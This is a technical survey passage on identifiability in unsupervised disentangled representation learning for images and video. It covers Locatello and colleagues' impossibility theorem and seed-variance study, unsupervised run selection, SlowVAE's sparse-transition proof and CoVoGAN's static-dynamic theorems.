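Locatello and colleagues present their theorem as related to these results. They consider the new part to be the explicit construction of two sets of latents that are completely entangled with each other. According to *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025), the unrestricted problem remains unidentifiable, but data from several different environments can make it identifiable.

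### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers arbitrary generators. It shows that for any model with the right factors there is another with the wrong ones, but someone building a model may have reasons to rule out the second.

Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the original code to a rotated one, since a network can undo the rotation with one extra linear layer. A better reason comes from Simon and colleagues' rule that small changes in different factors should change the image in perpendicular directions. Let $b$ be the change in the image from a small increase in brightness and $s$ the change from a small increase in size, and suppose they are perpendicular. The rotated entries change the image by $(b-s)/\sqrt2$ and $(b+s)/\sqrt2$, whose dot product is $(\|b\|^2-\|s\|^2)/2$. This is zero only if brightness and size change the image equally strongly. Otherwise, the rotated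 code violates the rule.

Ordinary VAEs have a similar preference by accident. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) relies on an analysis of this effect that Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius published the same year. A VAE's encoder usually represents its uncertainty separately for each entry of the code. Combined with the KL term, this pushes the decoder towards entries whose local effects on the picture are perpendicular, and it separates factors by how much they change the picture. The choice of encoder can therefore favour some factors over others even when the objective alone does not. Whether the resulting factors match the true ones depends on the data.

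Locatello and colleagues draw the same distinction. The model's inductive bias favours one of the equivalent codes, and the data must have the structure that makes that code the right one.

The theorem requires a density, so it does not strictly apply to factors with a few fixed values, such as the Sprites outfits. The arithmetic code for tops and trousers shows that the same problem arises for them. The theorem also covers only factorised priors, where every latent is independent of the others, whereas most video models make each dynamic code depend on the earlier ones. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for other priors.

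### A rotation that depends on the person

The structure of a video model rules out some rotations. Mixing the static code $f$ with a dynamic code $z_t$ would produce a "static" entry that changes from frame to frame, which a model with one $f$ per clip cannot represent. Other kinds of rotation do fit the structure. The following example is an original illustration, not a result from a paper.

Let the dynamic code have two entries, one that turns the head left or right and one that tilts it up or down, with a prior that treats them alike:

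$$z_t=0.9\,z_{t-1}+0.44\,\epsilon_t$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh pair of independent standard Gaussians, and so is the first code $z_1$. Now choose an angle $\theta(f)$ that depends on who is in the clip, and rotate all of the clip's dynamic codes by it:

$$\hat z_t=R(\theta(f))\,z_t,\qquad \hat D(f,\hat z_t)=D\big(f,\,R(\theta(f))^{-1}\hat z_t\big)$$

The prior is the same in every direction, so the rotated codes follow it exactly for every person. They are therefore independent of $f$, and their two entries are independent of each other. The new decoder undoes the rotation before drawing, so the videos have the same distribution as before.

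Suppose the angle is 0 degrees for Anna and 90 degrees for Ben. Raising the first entry turns Anna's head but tilts Ben's. If Ben shakes his head and a user decodes his dynamic codes with Anna's static code, the resulting video shows Anna nodding.

This model would pass most checks that need no labels. It reconstructs the clips as well as the original model does, its samples look the same, and tests of independence between its codes detect no dependence. It also has no leakage under Berman and colleagues' strict definition, since the dynamic codes hold no information about who is in the clip and the static code holds none about the movement.

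The perpendicularity that VAEs favour does not exclude it either. For Ben, a quarter turn swaps the two entries and reverses the sign of one, so their effects on the picture stay perpendicular. Swapping entries is harmless in an image model because it applies to every picture, but here it applies only to some people. However, a network that varies smoothly from person to person would have to pass through intermediate angles for people who resemble both Anna and Ben, and a VAE might avoid those angles. DiffSDA has no KL term and learns its prior after the codes, so nothing in its training loss requires the prior to be round.

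Labels for head pose reveal the problem. If half the people have an angle of 0 degrees and half an angle of 90 degrees, each entry has an absolute correlation of 0.5 with each movement across the whole dataset, so MCC is 0.50. Computed for one person at a time, MCC is 1. This pattern suggests that the meaning of the entries depends on the static code. A swap test would also reveal this if the judge measures head direction, but exploring the sliders on a single face would not.

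### Twelve thousand models

The theorem shows only that an unsupervised method can go wrong. To see what happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained six variants of the VAE on seven image datasets. Each variant changes the training objective to encourage separation. β-VAE gives the KL term more weight, and AnnealedVAE gradually loosens a limit on how much information the code can hold. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between entries of the code, while two versions of DIP-VAE push the distribution of codes over the whole dataset towards one with independent entries.

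They gave every method the same network, ten latent variables and the same length of training. They tried six strengths of each method's extra term and trained each combination with 50 random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. This made 12,600 runs, where a run is one training of a model with a given seed and settings.

They then measured how much of the variation in scores each choice explained. The training objective, meaning which of the six methods produced the run, explained 37% of the variance on average. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. A run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

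The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives the mean over the six scores that Locatello and colleagues computed.

| Dataset | Objective alone | Objective and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 65% | 83% | 17% |
| dSprites on patches of *The Scream* | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| dSprites in random colours | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
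| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| dSprites on noise | 19% | 32% | 68% |

The seed's share of the variance also depends on the score. Averaged over datasets, it is about 27% for DCI disentanglement and 51% for SAP. Probably only a little of this is noise in the scores, because Locatello and colleagues found in their 2020 follow-up that computing a score twice on 10,000 examples gave nearly the same ranking of models.

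No method was consistently best, and the scores did not fully agree on which runs were good. All the scores except modularity were correlated, strongly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions and mildly on the other datasets. The most closely correlated pairs were BetaVAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement, but even these can conflict. The 2020 study shows two Shapes3D models whose latents look about equally well separated when varied by hand. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the other has 0.33 and 0.94, so the two scores rank the models in opposite orders.

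Locatello and colleagues also tested the common argument that disentanglement lets later learning succeed with fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each model's code, then divided the accuracy with 100 training examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. On dSprites they tended to have higher accuracy overall, but that could be because some scores partly measure how much information the code contains. On Cars3D this link was weak or absent.

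As they acknowledge, that negative result is narrow, because few of the models were well disentangled and predicting the factors is only one use of a code. Their 2020 study cites other work that found disentanglement helped with fairness and with reasoning about sequences of images. None of these experiments tested whether people understood the codes.

The study used still images, mostly synthetic, with independent factors that took all their values equally often. Footage of people is real and moving, and its factors are less independent and their values less evenly distributed. But it also provides the order of the frames, which the image models did not have. The work on video methods described so far includes no comparable study with 50 seeds per setting, so it is unknown how much of the reported differences between these methods comes from the seed.

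### Choosing a run without labels

If the seed matters this much, a builder needs a way to pick a good run. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that can be computed during training without labels: reconstruction error, the KL term, the training objective and the estimated dependence between entries. Some correlated with the disentanglement scores on some datasets, but there was no clear pattern.

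They also tested whether settings chosen on a labelled dataset carry over to an unlabelled one. They picked a seed, a score and a dataset at random and found the setting that scored highest. Then they compared a run with that setting and a different seed against a run chosen completely at random. They repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often the first run scored at least as well as the second.

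| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A useless selection method would succeed about half the time. The 80.7% is for the easiest case, where the labels come from the same dataset, and even then the chosen setting does worse than a random run about one time in five. With a new dataset and a new score, the advantage almost disappears. When Locatello and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with an eighth dataset, the success rate was 81.9% in the easiest case and 52.7% with a new dataset and score.

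The second figure is closer to a video builder's situation. A builder who tunes a model on Sprites, where labels come with the data, and then trains it on unlabelled interviews has changed the dataset. If the builder wants viewers of the interviews to be able to predict what an entry does, the measure has changed too.

### What a paper should say about its runs

Suppose a method's scores across seeds are roughly Gaussian, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of ten runs will then score about 0.75 on average, and the best of 50 about 0.82. If a paper reports only its best run, the score therefore depends partly on how many runs its team had the compute to do. A rival method with a higher mean of 0.65 will look worse if its paper reports the average.

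A new run with the winning settings would score about 0.69 on average, not 0.75, if ten runs come from randomly chosen methods and strengths and these choices explain 59% of the variance, as they did on average in the study. The rest of the winning run's lead would be due to chance.

Locatello and colleagues make a related point about existence. Showing that some setting and some seed reach a high score proves that a good model exists, but gives no help to someone who has to find it. Several rules for reporting follow:

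- Fix the number of seeds and settings before training, and give every method the same number.
- Report the mean, the spread and the number of runs. If the pictures come from the best run, explain how a reader without labels could have found it.
- Choose settings on one group of seeds and report results on fresh ones.
- Measure the spread by retraining, not by scoring the same trained model several times.
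- Declare every use of labels, including a researcher's own look at the output.

*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) argues that picking runs by eye is supervision and that researchers should report it as such. Someone who keeps a run because one slider neatly turns the head has used knowledge that the training data did not contain.

The spread also makes small differences between methods unreliable. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and ten runs per method, the difference between two means has a standard error of about 0.045, so a lead of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Fifty runs per method reduce the error to 0.02. Most video models take far more compute to train than these small image models, which makes 50 runs unrealistic, so papers on them should not claim small leads.

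### Ranking runs by agreement

Duan and colleagues proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which selects runs by scoring each one on how well it matches the others. If the accidental bias in VAEs steers good runs towards one particular code, those runs should match, apart from the order and sign of the code's entries. Bad runs can go wrong in many ways, so they should not match.

It trains the same model with many seeds and encodes the same images with every run. For a pair of runs, it measures how strongly each entry of one code relates to each entry of the other, and ignores entries that carry almost no information. For every remaining entry it computes

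$$\frac{r_{\max}^2}{\sum r}$$

where the $r$ are the strengths of that entry's relations with all entries of the other run, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest. The score for the pair is the average of these values, and the run's final score is the median over its pairs.

If two runs with two latents each agree perfectly, each latent has a correlation of 1 with one latent in the other run and 0 with the other, and the pair scores 1. If one code is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other, all the rank correlations are about 0.69 and the pair scores about 0.35. But two runs whose codes are both rotated by the same 45 degrees from the true factors also score 1. Agreement shows that training reliably produces the same code, but only the argument about the bias connects that code to the true factors.

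Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, many of them from Locatello and colleagues' study. UDR's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with those from four scores that use labels. This rose to 0.60 when runs were compared across all settings instead of within one. The labelled scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.54 means that UDR and a labelled score put two random runs in the same order about 69% of the time, compared with 74% for two labelled scores. UDR ranks runs better than the quantities that training already produces. On dSprites, its correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.51 when each run was compared with five others and 0.61 when each was compared with 45.

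Unlike labelled scores, UDR also does not penalise a model for describing colour by hue when the labels use red, green and blue, because it only measures whether runs agree. In one comparison, two models had similar scores on the labelled FactorVAE metric, 0.774 and 0.751. Their UDR scores were 0.444 and 0.607, and on inspection the second model separated the factors better.

However, the method scores runs by how well they agree with each other, so it cannot find a single good run among bad ones. It also tends to favour models that find fewer factors, because current methods often separate factors more cleanly when they drop some of them. Duan and colleagues assume that each factor is a single continuous quantity, and that the runs come from VAEs with the right kind of bias. There is no reason to expect that bias in a diffusion decoder trained without a KL term. Low agreement between seeds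 could still be a useful warning for dynamic codes, because two runs with different person-dependent rotations would match poorly when the tester pools many people.

### A hundred labels

The theorem does not apply once some examples have labels, because the true factors are then partly observed. Labelling those examples may be easier than finding a way to choose the right run without labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues trained over 52,000 models on four image datasets to find out how few labels are enough.

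With 100 labelled images, which is 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D, MIG and DCI disentanglement could be used to pick out good runs and settings. Selection still worked when the labels had at most five levels per factor, or when each label had a 10% chance of being random. Labelling only two of the factors worked less well but was still useful. The paper recommends labelling many factors roughly rather than a few precisely.

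Using the labels during training worked better still. Of the 100 labelled images, 90 went to an extra loss term that ties each factor to its own entry, and ten were kept for choosing a run. This beat unsupervised training with labelled selection in 70.5% of trials. That share fell to 64.8% with coarse labels and 67.5% with noisy ones, and the advantage vanished when only two factors had labels. An encoder trained on the labelled images alone did worse than methods that also used the unlabelled ones, so the unlabelled data still helped a good deal.

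A hundred labels may not be enough for video, because these models had only ten latents and DiffSDA's code has hundreds. The labels must also cover the factors that matter. A builder can ask people to mark head direction or hair colour in 100 clips, but cannot ask them to label a factor that nobody has thought of, and finding such factors is one reason for training without labels.

### The order of the frames

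Locatello and colleagues suggested leaving the purely unsupervised, static setting. They mention data in known groups and models that interact with their surroundings, but consider data with temporal structure particularly interesting. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) likewise describe how recent work has made nonlinear ICA identifiable by using temporal structure or an additional observed variable.

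The counterexamples of the 1990s assume that samples are independent and unordered. The frames of a clip have an order, which provides information that shuffled images lack. When Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues considered using this order in 2019, they knew of no quantitative evidence that it improved scores on their datasets, and they expected it to require more computation.

Order alone is also not enough. In the example with Anna and Ben, the prior uses time, since each code depends on the one before it, but the rotation goes undetected because the prior treats the two movements identically. If people shook their heads faster than they nodded, Ben's first entry would change at a different speed from Anna's, and the unlabelled clips would contain evidence against the rotated code.

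## Using assumptions about time to make the factors recoverable

Two frames a twentieth of a second apart usually show the same person in the same clothes, light and room, in almost the same pose. Model builders can turn this into an assumption about how factors change from frame to frame. With a suitable assumption, the rotated codes used to prove Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem no longer fit the data as well as the true code, and several groups have proved which codes still do. The proofs apply only to footage that satisfies the assumption, so model builders have to judge whether theirs does.

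### Early results

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, assumed that each factor is more active in some stretches of time than in others. Suppose a man in an interview shakes his head a lot for ten seconds, then mostly nods for ten. Rotating the two movements by 45 degrees gives two mixtures whose covariance is half the difference between the variances of shaking and nodding, so the mixtures are correlated in both stretches. Rescaling the movements could equalise their variances and remove the correlation in one stretch, but no single rescaling works for both.

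Their method, time-contrastive learning, cuts the recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment a single frame came from. With unlimited data and a perfect classifier, the network's last hidden layer contains a linear mixture of simple functions of the factors, such as their squares. Linear ICA then separates these functions. The proof requires the factors' activity levels to vary independently enough of each other. Squaring loses the sign, so the result shows how far the head has turned but not which way. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the direction is recoverable in some cases, including Gaussian factors, but warn that the procedure in their proof may be very difficult to implement.

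A year later, *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) introduced permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), which trains a network to distinguish short windows of the recording from windows whose order has been scrambled. The factors' level of activity need not change over time, but each factor must depend strongly on its own past, and in a non-Gaussian way. For Gaussian factors, PCL undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing, leaving a linear mixture that can include a rotation.

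*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* extended both sets of conditions within one framework, in which the factors are independent given an extra observed variable, such as the time or the previous frame. In 2020 Khemakhem and colleagues applied this idea to VAEs in their identifiable VAE. Klindt and colleagues point out that, in the identifiable VAE's theory, the previous frame can affect how widely a factor varies but not where its distribution is centred. The theory therefore does not cover a factor that usually stays close to its last value.

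Also in 2020, Locatello and colleagues trained on pairs of images that differ in only some of their factors, as two frames of a clip often do. Klindt and colleagues tested SlowVAE against PCL and Ada-GVAE, the leading method from that work.

### SlowVAE

SlowVAE assumes that most factors barely change from one frame to the next, while a few jump. It has no separate static code. Each entry of the code starts from a standard Gaussian and then changes according to

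$$p(z_t|z_{t-1})\propto\prod_i\exp\big(-\lambda\,|z_{t,i}-z_{t-1,i}|^{\alpha}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the typical size of a change and $\alpha$ the shape of the distribution. With $\alpha=2$ the changes are Gaussian. With $\alpha=1$ they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails, and smaller values of $\alpha$ make the changes sparser still.

Suppose a ball moves sideways by a distance of 1, and $\lambda=1$. If one entry of the code holds horizontal position and another holds vertical position, the Laplace prior gives the move a negative log-probability of 1 + 0 = 1, leaving out constants. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, both entries change by 0.71 and the value rises to 1.41, or to 1.68 with $\alpha=0.5$. Under a Gaussian prior it is 1 for both codes, because 0.71² + 0.71² = 1, so the prior cannot distinguish them.

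Rotation instead lowers the Laplace cost of a diagonal move from 1.41 to 1, so the prior favours the true axes only if real moves follow them often enough. When two factors change independently and their changes follow the Laplace distribution, the average cost per step is 2.00 for the true code and 2.12 for the rotated one. With unlimited data, any such difference is enough to rule out the rotated code.

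Klindt and colleagues' theorem makes this exact. Suppose the true process and the learned model both have the form above, with the same $\lambda$ and the same $\alpha<2$. Both decoders must be differentiable almost everywhere and never turn two different codes into the same image. If the model also reproduces the distribution of pairs of neighbouring frames exactly, its code equals the true one except for the order and signs of the entries. The argument runs as follows:

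1. Let $h$ be the map between the true code and the learned one. Both models generate the same pairs of frames, so $h$ must leave the distribution of pairs of codes unchanged.
2. Take pairs in which nothing moves. They all have the same transition cost, so only the starting Gaussian can distinguish them. It depends on the distance from the origin, which $h$ must therefore preserve.
3. The transition cost must then match as well, so $h$ preserves $\sum_i|\Delta_i|^\alpha$, where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in entry $i$, for every pair of codes. Klindt and colleagues conclude that $h$ is a linear map plus a possible shift. Since it also preserves distance from the origin, it can only rotate or reflect.
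4. A step of length 1 along an axis has a sum of 1. After a rotation the sum is larger than 1 unless the step still lies along an axis, because $|v|^\alpha>v^2$ for any $v$ strictly between 0 and 1. So $h$ can only reorder the axes or reverse them.

Factors can be recovered even when they change at the same speed, as long as their changes are sparse and independent. Under these conditions, head shaking and nodding can follow exactly the same law.

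SlowVAE trains on pairs of frames with the usual reconstruction and KL terms, plus a penalty on unlikely changes:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t|x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|z_{t-1})\big)\big]$$

Klindt and colleagues chose $\gamma=10$ and $\lambda=6$ without labels, using Duan and colleagues' ranking of runs by agreement, and kept these values for every dataset.

### Are real movements sparse?

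To find out, Klindt and colleagues used segmentation masks, which mark the pixels belonging to each object, to measure how objects move in existing video collections. They took 82,506 pairs of frames from KITTI-MOTS, a collection of street scenes with pedestrians, and 234,652 pairs from YouTube-VOS. For each pair they recorded the change in the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area, then fitted $\alpha$.

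| Source | Area | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-MOTS | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| YouTube-VOS | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

All six values are far below the Gaussian value of 2, and on the KITTI data they stayed below 1 at longer time gaps. This is good evidence that each factor, measured alone, changes sparsely. But the theorem also requires the factors to change independently, which separate measurements cannot show. For example, if the people in a collection either stand still or walk fast, and the walkers head in all directions equally often, changes in horizontal and vertical position would both be sparse by this measure. But the distribution of those changes would be the same after rotating the axes, so it could not identify the original two factors.

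Position and apparent size are linked in filmed video, which violates the requirement that factors be independent. Klindt and colleagues tested whether this matters on Natural Sprites, drawings of simple shapes whose position and size follow the YouTube measurements. They removed the dependence by combining, for example, one clip's horizontal movement with another's vertical movement. MCC rose from 49.1 to 52.9, but the change was not significant. On a version of the data with rounded values, keeping the dependence gave higher scores overall, and three of the seven differences were significant. So dependence did no clear harm, at least for pictures of a single white shape.

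The masks also contain no information about hair colour, lighting or facial expression. Sparse changes can help separate hair colour from head angle but not from skin colour, because hair and skin colour both usually stay constant throughout a clip. Any rotation of the two is then also constant and has the same transition penalty.

### Results

Klindt and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds on several kinds of image pairs. KITTI Masks consists of silhouettes of single pedestrians, with the measured position and area as the factors to recover. The table gives the average MCC out of 100. The last column is for a model that replaces SlowVAE's Laplace prior with a Gaussian-style penalty, which pulls the code distributions of the two frames together. It shows the best result from the six penalty strengths they tried.

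| Image pairs | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE | Gaussian-style, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, Laplace changes | 67.9 | 56.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 |
| dSprites, random changes | 41.6 | 46.0 | 58.8 | not reported |
| KITTI Masks, 0.05 s apart on average | 52.6 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 63.1 |
| KITTI Masks, 0.15 s apart on average | 58.5 | 67.6 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| Natural Sprites, continuous | 51.7 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 35.2 |

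SlowVAE clearly outperforms PCL and Ada-GVAE on KITTI Masks at the longer gap between frames. It also does well on dSprites with random changes, which violate its assumptions. On continuous Natural Sprites it scores slightly below PCL, but the differences are smaller than the spread between seeds. The score there includes shape and orientation, which MCC handles badly because one is a category and the other an angle. Both also stay fixed within each pair, so movement gives no information about them.

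The last column weakens the case for sparsity on the pedestrian silhouettes. With its best setting, the Gaussian-style version scored 78.2 against SlowVAE's 79.6, a gap well within the variation between seeds. That comparison favours the Gaussian-style version, because its setting was the best of six chosen by score, and the other five scored between 60.7 and 73.8. Still, the models may find the right axes on this dataset partly because ordinary VAE training favours entries with perpendicular effects on the picture. The Laplace prior has a much larger advantage on dSprites and Natural Sprites.

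The score rose as the gap between frames grew, then levelled off. Klindt and colleagues suggest that more distant frames differ more and so carry more information. They also note that $\alpha$ rises with the gap, which brings the data closer to the $\alpha=1$ that SlowVAE assumes.

### CoVoGAN

SlowVAE allows every factor to change over time. Most video models instead use a static code $f$ for the whole clip and a dynamic code $z_t$ for each frame. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved theorems for this structure in *Controllable Video Generation with Provable Disentanglement*. Their model, CoVoGAN, is a GAN whose dynamic code has one entry per motion factor. Each motion factor depends on the motion factors of earlier frames and on its own random noise.

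If the conditions of the block-wise theorem hold, the learned static code as a whole contains exactly the information in the true one, though its entries may be mixed together in any way. The component-wise theorem adds three conditions. If these also hold, each entry of the learned dynamic code corresponds to one motion factor. The examples of footage in the table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

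| Condition | Used for | In plain words | Footage that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | both | The model generates videos with the same distribution as the real ones | Any footage, if training is imperfect |
| Positive density | both | Every combination of latent values can occur | Sprites, where walking and slashing never share a clip |
| Minimal changes | both | Different distributions of the code always lead to different distributions of the next frame, and a similar rule links the frames before and after | A light that flickers at random and leaves no trace in the next frame |
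| Weak monotonicity | both | Two different codes never give the same distribution of frames | A hand that moves behind someone's back |
| Smooth density | motion factors | The probability of each movement varies smoothly | An object that stays exactly still in many frames |
| Sufficient changes | motion factors | The past affects the distribution of each motion factor in enough different ways | Movement with Gaussian noise of constant size |
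| Conditional independence | motion factors | Given the previous frame, the learned motion entries are independent of each other and of the static code | A head and eyes that turn together within one frame |

Shen and colleagues call the conditions on the data mild and say that real video naturally satisfies them. The examples suggest that some ordinary footage does not.

Part of the block-wise proof shows that the true static code can be recovered from the learned static code alone. Shen and colleagues first establish that the learned code contains enough information to recover all the true latent variables. If recovering the true static code also required the learned dynamic code, different dynamic codes would give different true static codes. But positive density means that any two dynamic codes can occur in the same clip, where the true static code must be the same in every frame.

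In Sprites, a knight's slashing and walking poses never appear in the same clip, so the step fails and the static code can store the action.

The theorem shows that the learned static code contains no motion, but the dynamic code may still contain appearance. An earlier version of the paper, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), ruled this out by also requiring the learned static and dynamic codes to be independent. The published block-wise theorem does not list that condition, although the text still describes independence as necessary. It is therefore safer to treat independence as a condition of the theorem.

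Even with independent codes, the block-wise theorem allows the rotation in the example of Anna and Ben, where the same entry turns her head but tilts his. Only the condition of sufficient changes can exclude it, and the Gaussian prior in that example violates this condition. Let $\eta$ be the log-density of a motion factor whose mean $m$ depends on its previous value and whose noise has a constant standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

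$$\frac{\partial^2\eta}{\partial z_t\,\partial z_{t-1}}=\frac{m'(z_{t-1})}{\sigma^2},\qquad\frac{\partial^3\eta}{\partial z_t^2\,\partial z_{t-1}}=0$$

For $n$ motion factors, the condition collects both derivatives for every factor into a vector of $2n$ numbers, and requires $2n$ linearly independent such vectors for different values of the past. With constant Gaussian noise, the same half of the numbers is zero in every vector, so the condition can't be met, however complicated the function $m$ is. The past has to affect something besides the mean, such as the amount of noise, or the noise has to be non-Gaussian.

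SlowVAE's Laplace prior does not satisfy the conditions either, because its peak is not smooth. The two theorems therefore cover different kinds of movement. CoVoGAN's theorem does not cover objects that mostly stand still, which the mask measurements suggest are common.

Anna and Ben also show why positive density matters for the motion factors. Suppose head turning and tilting follow the same non-Gaussian distribution, and a model swaps the two entries for Ben only. The distribution of the videos does not change. The theorem excludes this model because it assumes that the static code varies continuously, with a full range of people between Anna and Ben, and a smooth model cannot switch the entries partway through that range. With a set of cartoon characters and nobody in between, the swap remains possible. Applying SlowVAE's argument separately to each person leaves the same problem.

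The component-wise theorem recovers the factors less exactly than SlowVAE does. *TRACE* (2026) gives the usual definition, under which a learned entry may be any strictly increasing or decreasing function of the true factor. SlowVAE also fixes the scale, but only because Klindt and colleagues assume that each factor follows a standard Gaussian. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) extends block-wise results to models with several layers of latent variables, again assuming a smooth, positive density and enough variation over time.

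### When appearance affects movement

Fish and people move differently, so what a clip shows affects how things in it move. Shen and colleagues address this by rewriting each movement as a function of the static code and some independent noise, then treating the noise as the dynamic code. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer built a model around the same idea in *Sequential Representation Learning via Static-Dynamic Conditional Disentanglement* (2024), before their proposal about perpendicular changes.

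They define a static factor as one that stays the same within every clip of the dataset, and a dynamic factor as one that can change within at least some clips. In their model, appearance may influence movement, but movement cannot influence appearance, because anything that depends on a changing factor would also change. The dynamic code contains only the information about movement that the static code doesn't already provide.

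Suppose tall people take 0.9 strides per second on average and short people 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. A tall man taking 1.0 strides per second is one standard deviation above the average for his height. His dynamic code represents that deviation, so decoding it with a short woman's static code gives 1.2 strides per second. A judge who expected the swap to preserve his stride rate would count it as a failure, although the model did what its definition requires.

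The model estimates a static code from each frame separately, then shuffles these estimates among the frames before reconstructing the clip. Storing frame 2's pose in its estimate does not help if that estimate is used to rebuild frame 5. A normalizing flow, a network that can run exactly in both directions, turns the frames' features into dynamic codes given the static code. Simon and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a perfectly trained model of this kind separates the static factors from the remaining movement.

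When the factors were independent, Simon and colleagues' model performed about as well as earlier ones. It preserved the expression in 84.32% of the MUG faces, against 85.71% for SPYL. The difference was larger when they used datasets in which appearance and movement were linked. The table shows how often a static factor was preserved when they resampled the dynamic code.

| Dataset and link | Static factor checked | Li and Mandt | C-DSVAE | SPYL | Simon and colleagues |
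|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shapes that rotate, and bounce according to their size | Shape | 32.66% | 74.32% | 33.28% | 98.98% |
| Robot arm whose motion depends on the background light and the object's size | Object shape | 28.29% | 43.81% | 16.78% | 90.15% |
| Sprites with more varied characters | Orientation | not reported | 33.32% | 33.32% | 99.94% |

The older models either make the appearance and dynamic codes independent or extract them separately. They have no proper place for information that appearance and movement share, so the dynamic code tends to absorb some of the appearance.

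Simon and colleagues require that the dynamic code share no information with the static code and that the decoder be invertible. The rotated code for Anna and Ben meets both requirements, so these requirements do not guarantee that a dynamic entry has the same effect on everyone.

Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that what counts as static depends on the dataset rather than on human intuition. Their Sprites characters never turn round within a clip, so the direction they face is static, though most viewers would call it part of the movement. Conversely, if one person in thousands of clips takes off a jacket, wearing a jacket becomes a dynamic factor for everybody.

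### Checking the assumptions on real clips

Occlusion is the most visible way that video breaks the theorems' assumptions. When someone's hand is behind their back, every position of the hand there gives the same frame. SlowVAE's theorem requires a different image for every code, and CoVoGAN's weaker condition still requires a different distribution of images. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion may make the true decoder impossible to invert. FaceForensics, one of Shen and colleagues' datasets, avoids the problem because it consists of mostly frontal faces with nothing in front of them. Someone building a model from footage of people crossing a street cannot avoid occlusion this way, but can count how often the objects of interest disappear.

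Nobody knows the true number of factors in filmed footage. Shen and colleagues advise using the fewest dynamic entries that still let the model match the data, and in practice they set the number by hand. They used four for FaceForensics and 12 each for time-lapse skies and camera movements through houses. Four entries can't separately hold head turning, tilting, blinking, gaze, eyebrows and speech, so some must share an entry or be lost. If there are too many entries, the spare ones will probably copy a motion or pick up some appearance, because CoVoGAN's training rewards dynamic entries that influence the video.

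Training can also fail even as the loss improves. Klindt and colleagues tested SlowVAE on data with just two factors, one of which had a weaker effect. When that effect was less than 0.4 times the other's, the model ignored the weaker factor, and MCC fell while the training loss kept improving. A normalizing flow trained with the same assumption about movement recovered both factors. SlowVAE did better when the data had many more dimensions than the code, as video does, but a small movement such as a blink might still be lost this way.

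SlowVAE's settings don't match its theorem, because the model uses $\alpha=1$ while the measurements suggest about 0.5. Klindt and colleagues chose 1 because it gives a simple formula for the loss. They consider it a strength of the method that it gives good results despite such mismatches, and they call the effect of violated assumptions an important open question.

### What a proof means for a trained model

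The theorems assume a model that reproduces the data distribution exactly. No real model does, and none of these results limits how wrong the code can be when the fit is nearly exact. In the Laplace example, a code rotated by 45 degrees fits worse by only 0.12 units of log-probability per step. SlowVAE multiplies that difference by ten in its loss, but it could still easily be smaller than the error in reconstructing thousands of pixels. Realistic samples therefore do not show that the axes are right. On FaceForensics, CoVoGAN reached an MCC of only 33.78%, even though every motion entry would match a true factor if its theorem's assumptions held.

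The proofs are still useful for choosing a prior. Independent Gaussian changes of equal size cannot determine the axes, so a model builder who assumes them needs something else to do so, such as labels or the VAE's preference for perpendicular effects.

The theorems also imply that if two runs satisfy all the conditions, their motion entries must agree except for order and stretching, both for each person separately and for everyone together. If the entries differ in any other way, at least one condition has failed.

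None of this establishes that people can interpret the code. Assumptions about time can identify factors that never change within a clip at most as a group, so hair colour may not get its own entry. Even if an entry recovers head angle perfectly, the image may change so unevenly as the entry is adjusted that a viewer can't predict the effect of a small adjustment. When appearance affects movement, a correct dynamic entry may mean "faster than usual for someone of this height", which is much harder to guess from a few examples than walking speed. Klindt and colleagues compared the images produced by varying each entry of SlowVAE and of an ordinary β-VAE trained on the pedestrian silhouettes. They saw no significant difference, although SlowVAE's entries matched the measured positions and sizes better.

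## Testing whether people understand the factors

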